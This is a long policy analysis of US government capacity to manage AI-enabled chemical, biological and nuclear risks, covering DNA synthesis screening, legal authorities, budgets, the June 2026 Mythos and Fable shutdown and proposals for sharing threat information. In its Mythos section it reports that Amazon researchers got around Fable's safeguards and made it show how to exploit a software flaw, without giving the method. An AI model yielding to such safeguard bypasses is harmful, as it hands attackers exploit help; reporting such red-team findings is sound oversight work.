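Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran Homeland Security's weapons office under Biden, argued in October 2026 that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now (*AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, Federal News Network, 2026). She is obviously attached to the office, which has since closed, but she also knows what its staff did. Her argument is compatible with either relying on existing institutions or creating a dedicated mission, because a taskforce would need experts in other agencies to carry out its requests.

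### Few people know both subjects

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the closest thing the US government has to a central pool of AI experts. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published in March 2026, puts CAISI's full-time staff at only 20 to 30. Weapons are a small part of their work. The White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in 15 recommended actions, from testing models for chemical and biological risks to helping organise a hackathon. If the staff divided their time equally among these actions, each would get two people at most.

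Federal pay makes it hard for agencies to hire more experts. In 2025 the standard federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while a typical software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. These obstacles apply mainly to AI specialists. Experts on pathogens or nerve agents probably get fewer high-paying offers, but they may be harder to replace because some of what they know comes from years of classified work.

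The shortage extends beyond CAISI. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a lack of technical talent across the federal government, although it mostly covers how agencies use AI in their own work.

A lack of government experts can also weaken the tests that companies run. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reported that AI companies wanted the government to tell them which biological risks mattered most, and that companies without their own biosecurity staff struggled to work this out. It called for the government's AI testing institute to remain the hub for this work and for more training in AI and biology together. That training would take years to produce experienced staff.

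The government already has some people with relevant expertise. In July 2025 more than 50 government experts attended an OpenAI summit on using its systems for biological defence. Attendance is a crude measure of expertise, but it suggests that part of the problem is that the experts are scattered.

### A screening policy 15 months late

The history of gene synthesis screening helps distinguish a shortage of staff from a shortage of legal power. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists synthesized poliovirus and private companies began taking precautions against misuse. The health department issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative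 think tank.

In April 2024 the Biden White House's science office (OSTP) issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which would require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening practices. Researchers were due to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

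The White House's replacement policy was due in August 2025. In June 2026, when it still had not appeared, scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. The White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will not take full effect until October 2027.

The new policy is considerably stricter than the old one. Suppliers must verify their customers and use screening tools that a government agency has tested, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Suppliers report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. A researcher who breaks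 the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

This partly supports the White House's reply to the Post. A depleted staff eventually produced a stronger policy than the larger team had. But the future of the country's old rules was in doubt for more than a year while AI models improved rapidly.

The government relied on its power to set conditions on its own research funding in both 2024 and 2026, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the delay. A shortage of experts and the administration's early focus on removing barriers to AI development are more plausible causes. More staff or more attention from senior officials might have fixed this problem without a new institution.

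### Powers that need a law

The screening policy still does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages suppliers to treat all orders the same way, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A taskforce could ask every supplier in the country to cooperate but could not punish any that refused.

Only Congress can close that gap. NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier selling to American customers, regardless of who funds the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would test the screening tools. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds unusually broad support for such legislation, including from industry, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

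The law has larger gaps on AI itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) notes that Congress has given no agency broad powers to regulate AI. There is also no overarching biosecurity law, and the main programme with enforceable penalties covers only certain organisms and toxins.

Two executive branch policies from 2026 only partly cover computational tools for designing organisms. In July, the White House restricted dangerous research on pathogens, including work that starts from a computer design. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as developing software that could help design new organisms, unless the research involves a country or other entity that the government considers a concern. A November screening policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily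 on the developers of AI design tools.

Presidents can sometimes rely on an older law for the authority they need. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. But a later president can end such a requirement, and Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

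Acting without clear authority also causes problems, as the June 2026 dispute over Mythos 5 suggests. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that reviewing AI models under unknown standards and "contested legal authority" is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. It also warns that intelligence agencies or the military could become the fallback in a crisis if civilian agencies lack the capacity to respond.

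Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough without clear triggers for government action, set in advance. Officials could agree on some triggers now, such as a test result that requires a meeting within 24 hours. But if officials at that meeting decided that a developer had to change its model and the developer refused, they would need a law that let them enforce the decision.

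The table separates what American officials can arrange now from what they would need Congress to do.

| Task | Possible under current law | What legislation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Conditions on federal research money | Duties for every supplier, whoever the customer is |
| Testing AI models | Voluntary agreements with developers | A duty to give testers access before release |
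| Overseeing AI design tools for biology | Limits on some research that uses their designs | Duties for the tools' developers |
| Coordinating agencies | Meetings, shared assessments and deadlines | New powers for any agency that cannot do its part |
| Sustaining a testing centre | Staff and money from its parent department | A legal mandate and a regular budget |

A taskforce might notice these gaps sooner and help draft the laws, but most of the new powers would probably go to departments, as in NTI's proposal. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) took a more direct approach, writing to the White House science office to ask what further authority it needed from Congress.

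### Money

Biodefence budgets have shrunk less than the White House team has. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The administration proposed further cuts. The council concluded in a separate analysis that the latest budget request did not match the administration's rhetoric on biosecurity.

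Those findings, public by August 2026, cover past spending and a presidential request that Congress can change, so they do not show how much agencies have to spend in the financial year that began in October. The council also complained that cuts and reorganisations had made the budget harder to follow. Even a clear total would be little help in judging coordination, because a team of 30 costs very little compared with vaccines, laboratories and hospitals.

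Funding for the new work on AI and DNA is particularly insecure. By March 2026 CAISI had received $30 million since its founding in 2024 and had no regular annual appropriation. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year.

NIST now has to run the screening scheme as well. It must write the standards, keep the list of dangerous sequences and test both suppliers and their screening tools, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money (Science, summarised in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University described screening as one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital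 preparedness.

Classified tests also need secure computers. In 2025 US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, bought 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing power of this kind. Commercial data centres were installing tens of thousands of the same chips. A taskforce that commissioned classified tests of frontier models could therefore have to wait for equipment, even if it made decisions quickly.

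### Britain and Australia

Budgets are the easiest way to compare the three countries, since governments seldom publish how many staff work on both CBRN weapons and AI. Using British government figures, the America First Policy Institute puts the total commitment to Britain's AI Security Institute at more than $330 million, over ten times what CAISI had received. Australia has promised its AI Safety Institute about A$30 million over four years, or roughly US$20 million. The totals cover different periods and include work besides weapons, but those differences are too small to account for Britain's lead.

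Britain is therefore in a better position to test models itself. But more money has not given it authority over American developers, and its institute relies on their cooperation to see models before release. Australia has the same problem and a much smaller budget. Its institute is not a regulator, so if a developer refused to cooperate, the government would have to find another agency with suitable powers or ask Parliament for new ones.

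Australia may have unused authority over DNA suppliers. If the interpretation of existing biosecurity law in a May 2026 letter to the agriculture minister is correct, Australia could require screening through one minister's decision, whereas the United States would need a vote in Congress.

American rules could also help other countries. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, which could spread the practice without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

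### Rebuilding or adding

The American cuts are good evidence that some agencies are weak, and supporters of a dedicated mission often cite them as evidence that a new body is needed. But if an office worked well until it lost its staff, the obvious response is to restaff it. Its former employees may be willing to return, and the surviving agencies already know how to work with it.

A taskforce could also set back that rebuilding. If it took ten specialists from CAISI, the centre would lose between a third and a half of its staff. The America First Policy Institute proposes ways to enlarge the pool of specialists, such as borrowing university scientists or letting industry technologists work for the government for up to 130 days a year. These would help whichever agency did the hiring.

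New bodies are also unusually easy to dismantle. In early 2025 a government memo appeared to direct agencies to dismiss employees still on probation. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that this included virtually all the staff of the institute, CAISI's predecessor, because it was so new. The administration clarified the memo and the institute survived. A taskforce that hired newcomers to government could be equally vulnerable to such cuts in its first years.

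Rebuilding has limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. Graham's *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (2026) reports that Homeland Security science officials say new technologies are forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents. If these assessments are right, restoring every post that existed in 2024 would leave some of the problem unsolved. The lost White House team worked on biology, so its return would do little to counter chemical or radiological weapons.

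The two options also overlap. That team sat close to the president, coordinated departments and gave leaders scientific advice, which is much of what a taskforce would do. Rebuilding it with a few AI specialists and a remit for all four kinds of weapon would come close to creating the dedicated mission. Supporters can fairly say that no single department could fill the gap the team left. Sceptics can answer that the White House had such a team, and it shrank quickly after a change of president.

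Delay makes the work harder whether existing agencies or a new body takes it on. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues that safety questions get more difficult as models improve. Filling existing vacancies would probably be quicker than designing a new body and negotiating its powers. Arnold and Mauroni doubted in August 2026 that reopening closed offices was politically possible, but the White House had already revived the pandemic office that spring.

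## Who acts when a company finds a dangerous capability or user

An AI company may be the first to see signs of a weapons threat. It might discover that its new model gives unusually good advice about a chemical weapon, or that one customer keeps asking for such advice. In the summer of 2026 the United States had no established channel for reporting either discovery, so the response depended largely on whom the company chose to contact. The reporting system of President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force may change that.

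### Why neither side can judge a threat alone

Companies can see what customers ask their AI models, while governments hold secret intelligence about possible attackers. Someone also has to check whether the models' answers were correct, which may take a weapons scientist.

The same gap affects the design of safeguards. Hersman argues that companies need intelligence about real attackers, because otherwise they are guarding against theoretical risks. If an intelligence service told a company that terrorist groups kept failing at a particular step, the company could train its filters to detect questions about that step. Without this information, it might block thousands of harmless chemistry questions and miss the ones about that step. Hersman and Nelson suspect that a lack of classified data is one reason some leading companies have retreated from their safety commitments, though they offer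 no direct evidence.

The shortage of AI experts in government makes it harder for officials to interpret what companies tell them. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring in outside specialists during a crisis.

### What stops them from sharing

Hersman expects security clearances for company staff to remain slow. Only US citizens can get them, which excludes many people at AI companies. She suggests relying on a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings on the most sensitive subjects. Agencies could also give engineers less secret versions of their reports.

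Laws against spreading weapons information can discourage companies from reporting what they find. A company's testers might, for example, get a model to produce something that resembles a nuclear secret. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that receiving or mishandling such information could bring criminal penalties, although its production by an AI model raises new legal questions. Checking a result can also be a crime if it requires making a controlled substance. Hersman adds that a company that passes on a sensitive finding may break export control law, so its lawyers may consider it safer not to report it.

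Privacy law limits what companies can say about their customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops firms that carry or store people's messages from voluntarily giving the contents to the government. They may do so if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. Lawyers can disagree about how far this law, written for early email, applies to chatbots. If it does apply, a few vague questions about poisons may not look like an emergency.

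O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research, write that companies also fear that handing over information could leak trade secrets and damage their reputations. The team proposes exempting reports from freedom of information requests and telling agencies not to collect details of how a company trained its model. If companies share information with each other, antitrust authorities may suspect collusion. Hersman proposes reducing that risk by combining anonymised data inside a government body.

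New legal protections would not remove distrust between AI companies and the government. In February 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Four months later, Anthropic and the administration had to settle an urgent security dispute in one day.

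### How Mythos went offline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to selected technology, financial and security organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Just Security cited reports that unauthorised users had also gained access to it.

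The White House had no settled response. One early proposal was to make developers prove that such models were safe before release, as drug companies must. By that evening the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process instead. Developers could give the government up to 30 days to test a model's cyber capabilities before sharing it more widely, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

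Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, before the agencies had time to set up this process. Mythos still went only to trusted partners, while Fable, which had safeguards, went to the public. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models for several risks, including biological weapons (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

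The complaint that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not explain.

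The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it cut off everyone. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, but *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

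Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

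A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order if, instead of dismissing the problem, it had fixed it or paused access. Outside specialists mostly sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the response was out of proportion to the report. A group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, asked the administration to lift the order, according to Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*.

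Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the technique, but Anthropic ran the tests itself. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

On 26 June the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. A new filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests.

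Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important models and to notify them quickly of significant misuse patterns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a broader commitment to report "any malicious activity", according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026). The difference matters for weapons threats because Anthropic's wording would let the company decide that one suspicious customer was not a significant pattern, while Lutnick's would require it to report that customer.

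### Export controls as an emergency brake

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on rules meant to keep technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used those rules to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

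It was also unclear whether the department could regulate the use of a model over the internet. It had advised companies in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

The department might have a better legal argument in a weapons case. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the law lets the department require licences for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used this power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A model that helped people make chemical weapons would fit the purpose of this power more closely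 than one that finds software flaws. But the department would still have to show that answering a foreigner's question online is an export, and an export rule would do little about an American attacker.

### What a cyber dispute says about weapons

The order came less than a day after Amazon's call, so the government can act quickly without a taskforce. But it had no agreed way to decide how serious the problem was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a common scale for techniques that defeat safeguards. It would measure how much extra ability a technique gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A similar scale for weapons would need advice from people who know what attackers lack.

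The facts would be harder to establish in a weapons case. Anthropic could run Amazon's test on other models and show the report to an outside expert. If the dispute concerned a nerve agent, checking the model's answers might require a specialised laboratory, and few people would be allowed to see the evidence. Officials might then need much longer than 18 days, or have to decide with less information.

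A pause would also achieve less against a biological threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, consider Mythos a relatively easy case because the owners of important software could use the model to find and repair flaws within weeks. Defences against a biological weapon, such as vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, take much longer to prepare. Early warning is therefore more valuable in biology, but they fear that the June order made it less likely, because executives who found dangerous biological abilities in a model might now hesitate to tell the administration.

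That fear is reasonable, but silence did not protect Anthropic. Another company reported the problem, and officials punished Anthropic for what they saw as a dismissive response. An executive could equally conclude that it is safer to call the government before a competitor does. The worse problem for companies may be that nobody could tell them in advance what would trigger an order. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of its latest model to a small group of partners.

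The episode is good evidence that the government improvises when it has to decide what to do about a model, but weaker evidence of how it handles suspicious customers, because the dispute did not involve one. In public accounts, neither the FBI nor the agencies that handle CBRN weapons played a significant part.

### Four proposals for sharing information

In July 2026, Hersman proposed a fusion centre, a standing unit where cleared staff from companies and agencies would work together. They would exchange intelligence, run classified tests of models and pass warnings both ways between companies and agencies, starting with biology. She does not name a host, but thinks the centre would need the intelligence agencies' secure facilities and legal authorities, and she models it on the National Counterterrorism Center.

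Hersman would bar the centre from collecting foreign intelligence or enforcing the law, and would prevent regulators from using its data to punish companies. Companies would share risky prompts and suspicious patterns of behaviour, but not logs that identify users. These limits would make companies more willing to join, but suspects' names would have to go to another organisation.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a simpler arrangement. The White House would make ODNI the federal hub for combining information about AI risks. ODNI would gather classified intelligence, and CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside testers. ODNI would then send the combined warnings to agencies and companies at suitable levels of secrecy. The memo also recommends that officials agree on warning signs in advance and link each one to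 a response. One drawback for weapons work is that ODNI cut back its own counterproliferation centre in 2025.

The 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues would create an office to receive reports about dangerous capabilities from developers, outside testers and whistleblowers. The office would sort the reports and send each one to a group of agencies led by the department with the most expertise, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the president and the National Security Council. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

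The paper illustrates the idea with an imaginary biological design tool. Before the tool's release, academic researchers find that it is unusually capable, and the coordinator alerts a group led by the defence or health department. A military laboratory checks the finding, and other agencies work on better DNA screening and vaccines. The example also gives a role to Homeland Security's weapons office, which has since closed. Any such plan will need regular updates as agencies change.

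In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving the government much stronger powers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and order other developers to improve their safeguards too.

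Ortega based this on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. In 2024, for example, the operator of an American nuclear plant reported that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Reports of near misses like this let regulators fix a weakness before it causes harm. Ortega acknowledges that developers could avoid reporting incidents by making fewer claims. The agency could address this by reviewing each national security case before release, but that would come close to licensing.

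| Proposal | Host | Members | Legal basis | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion centre (Hersman) | Not named, but supported by intelligence agencies | Cleared staff from companies and government | Could begin under a June 2026 presidential memorandum; some protections may need Congress | Share intelligence, test models and issue warnings |
| Federal fusion point (Rosen and Covino) | ODNI, working with CAISI | Federal agencies, with companies supplying and receiving information | White House decision | Combine and distribute information |
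| Capability coordinator (O'Brien and colleagues) | An office in the commerce, homeland security or energy department | Developers, testers, whistleblowers and groups of agencies | Preferably a law; otherwise voluntary reporting | Sort reports and pass them on |
| Incident regime (Ortega) | An unnamed government agency | Developers of frontier models | A new law | Require reports, investigate and order changes |

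Only Hersman's centre clearly requires a new standing organisation, though an existing agency could house it. A lead agency could run either the federal fusion point or the capability coordinator. The incident regime needs new legal powers more than a new institution, since Congress could give those powers to an existing department.

Cybersecurity already offers a precedent. The June executive order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws, a job beyond its traditional scope, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead on AI risks across the government. The government would have to give more weight to staff expertise when choosing a lead agency for weapons.

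None of the proposals fully explains who would settle a dispute between agencies. O'Brien and colleagues would send the gravest threats to the National Security Council, but a disagreement over a single suspect might not qualify. A taskforce under the national security adviser could be more useful in such cases.

### A customer who asks about a chemical weapon

Suppose an American AI company's filters block several requests from a customer who wants help with a chemical weapon. An employee reads the conversation and sees that the model answered a few questions before the filters began blocking requests. The customer has not named a target but has written angrily about a former employer.

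Currently, the company first decides whether to close the account, keep watching or call the FBI. Anthropic's agreement with the government might require a report, but other companies may not have such an agreement. The company's lawyers have to decide whether the case is an emergency under privacy law, and its safety team may not include a chemist. The company might call within an hour if it has a round-the-clock team, but otherwise it might take several days.

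Once the FBI knows about the customer, it can handle the case much like a tip from a worried neighbour. Agents can check the customer's history, ask suppliers about recent orders, seek a warrant for more records and ask the intelligence agencies whether the customer has foreign contacts.

The model itself may get less attention. CAISI could check whether the model's answers were correct and whether other customers could get them, but the FBI might not share evidence from an open investigation. Rival AI companies would not know that the customer might turn to them next. The Commerce Department could restrict the model, but only if someone told it about the problem. The longest delays are therefore likely to come before the company calls the government and while the government decides what to do about the model.

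The agencies and the company might also want different things. The FBI might ask the company to leave the account open so agents can watch the suspect. CAISI might want the company to repair the filters immediately, which could alert the suspect. The company might want to close the account to limit its liability. The National Security Council's staff could call a meeting, but they would first have to learn of the dispute.

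With a taskforce, the company would still call the FBI, which would alert the taskforce's duty officer at once. The officer would ask the intelligence agencies about the customer and send the model's answers, without the customer's name, to cleared weapons scientists. By the next evening, the scientists might find a serious mistake in the answers, which would give the FBI more time. If the answers were correct, customs officers and chemical suppliers might need a warning that night. If the FBI and CAISI still disagreed about the account, the national security adviser could press them to decide.

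The FBI could arrange much of this itself through standing agreements with CAISI and the intelligence agencies. It would be less suited to settling the argument over the account, because it would be one of the parties. But a taskforce could not obtain a warrant, force a change to the model or make the company call sooner.

A legal deadline could make companies report sooner, but the existing proposals do not quite cover this case. Ortega's rules would require the company to report within 24 hours if the model had given real help. If the filters had stopped every request, the developer's safety claims would still stand, so there might be nothing to report. The coordinator proposed by O'Brien and colleagues would receive reports about capabilities, so it might not hear about the customer either.

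A separate duty to report dangerous customers would need a high threshold. For example, if a hypothetical company had 200 million users and its filters flagged one in 100,000 each month, its staff would have 2,000 people to review monthly. Most would probably be students, novelists or people testing the filters. Reporting all of them would give the government more reports in a month than O'Brien and colleagues expected their whole office to handle in a year.

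The case would move more slowly if the customer lived in Melbourne, because the company would probably contact American officials, who would then have to pass the warning to Australian police or intelligence. Hersman thinks a fully international centre would take too long to negotiate. She would rather link the American centre to existing partners, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and perhaps later to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The June order may have made such cooperation harder. Hendrix reports that it left foreign governments alarmed about relying on American AI.

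### When no company sees the user

Suppose the same person runs an open-weight model on a home computer. With no company to report the plot, the FBI may hear about it only when a supplier questions an order or a relative calls the police, and a taskforce would not change that. Ortega leaves open-weight models for future research, but suggests that whoever hosts one could report incidents. This would help if the person used a hosted version, but not if they ran a private copy.

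Officials can still test the model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models that assume users will remove the built-in safeguards. Without such tests, they warn, officials frightened by a powerful new model may see a ban as their only choice. A taskforce could use a worrying test result to warn chemical suppliers and the police. But the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so American testers may not see one until anyone can download it.

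## What earlier coordinating bodies achieved

Hersman modelled her proposed fusion centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, one of several bodies that American leaders have created for dangers that involved several departments. Others include Homeland Security's weapons office, the White House directorate for global health security and, for a few months in 2014 and 2015, a White House Ebola coordinator. The four had very different powers and budgets, so their records offer some evidence of what a weapons taskforce would need.

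### The National Counterterrorism Center

More than a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA learned that two future hijackers might be heading for the United States. It did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission complained in 2004 that nobody had been able to gather intelligence on the case from across the government, assign tasks and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. Supporters of a weapons taskforce want it to do much the same things.

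President George W. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law that December. The Senate must confirm its director, who reports to the director of national intelligence on intelligence matters and to the president on counterterrorism planning. The centre can assign roles to departments in its plans, but the law bars it from directing the operations that follow. Its budget is secret. For much of its history it has had roughly 1,000 staff, many of them on loan from other agencies.

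The National Counterterrorism Center's most useful product is probably a shared database of known and suspected international terrorists, which supplies names to the government's watchlist. Before 2001, a border officer's chances of recognising a suspect depended on which agency held the file.

The centre's worst public failure came on Christmas Day 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about five weeks earlier, and Abdulmutallab's name was in the database but not on the no-fly list. The Senate Intelligence Committee later identified 14 failures across the government. It also found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, although Congress had created the centre for that purpose. This counts against the dedicated-mission view, because it shows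 that a body can be given a task by law and still assume that somebody else is doing it. After the attempted attack, the centre set up teams to follow up fragmentary leads.

Its planning staff had less influence than its analysts. The Project on National Security Reform, a nonprofit research group, studied the planners in 2010 and concluded that they lacked the authority to make departments follow their plans. Analysts could add value by reading everyone's files, but planners needed departments to change what they were doing.

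Since 2001, the United States has not suffered another terrorist attack on the scale of September 11. The centre may have helped prevent one, but so may locked cockpit doors, FBI investigations and the military campaign against al-Qaeda, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate their effects.

The 2004 law has kept the centre in existence for more than 20 years, but it does not guarantee its staffing. The centre's parent office, ODNI, shrank rapidly in 2026. *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* (Banco, 2026) reported that President Trump wanted the interim director, Bill Pulte, to cut further. By late June, staff on loan had apparently returned to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). A month later, Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces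 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Such cuts particularly endanger a centre that depends on borrowed analysts. Critics think the president is dismantling much of what the government built after 2001 (Myre, 2026, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*).

### From nuclear detection to every kind of weapon

Homeland Security's weapons office began as two offices. The larger was the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which President Bush created in 2005 and Congress put into law a year later. Its task was to plan a network of radiation detectors, find the gaps in it and help other agencies close them.

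The nuclear office's best-known project was an advanced monitor for scanning trucks and cargo containers. It failed field tests in 2009 and 2010, and the department cancelled it, according to *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In another review with the same title, GAO put the cost of deploying the monitor at more than $2 billion and criticised the office for concentrating on ports that already had detectors, which distracted it from the gaps it had identified elsewhere. A coordinating body with money to spend can end up managing its own large purchase instead of the wider problem.

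In December 2017 the Department of Homeland Security merged its nuclear office with its Office of Health Affairs, which dealt with biological and chemical threats, to form the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. A 2018 law confirmed the new office. The office had to develop the department's strategy for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and coordinate with other federal agencies. An assistant secretary ran it and reported to the secretary. The office could buy equipment for border officers and the Coast Guard, but it did not command them.

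The department requested about $330 million for the nuclear office and $111 million for the health office in their last year. By 2021 the merged office had $402 million, according to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022). Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* put its staff at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

The merger went badly for employees, even though the department had taken GAO's advice to consult them and form a leadership team for the change. In a 2019 government survey, the office scored 37.6 for employee engagement, while the next-lowest part of the department scored 57.1. Three years later, the office ranked 430th of 432 comparable federal organisations, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

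Officials blamed a clash of cultures between the two old offices, one of which had worked with physicists and police on detecting weapons, and the other with public health officials on preparing for attacks. Staff also worked under three acting heads, each with a different idea of the mission, before the first permanent assistant secretary arrived in August 2023. An AI weapons taskforce would bring together people with even less in common, such as software engineers, intelligence analysts and chemists, so its leader would need to stay long enough to settle its mission.

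In 2019, congressional committee leaders from both parties questioned the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about a Los Angeles Times investigation, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. The newspaper had spoken to more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, and reported that the department had quietly dismantled or reduced programmes for detecting and preventing terrorism.

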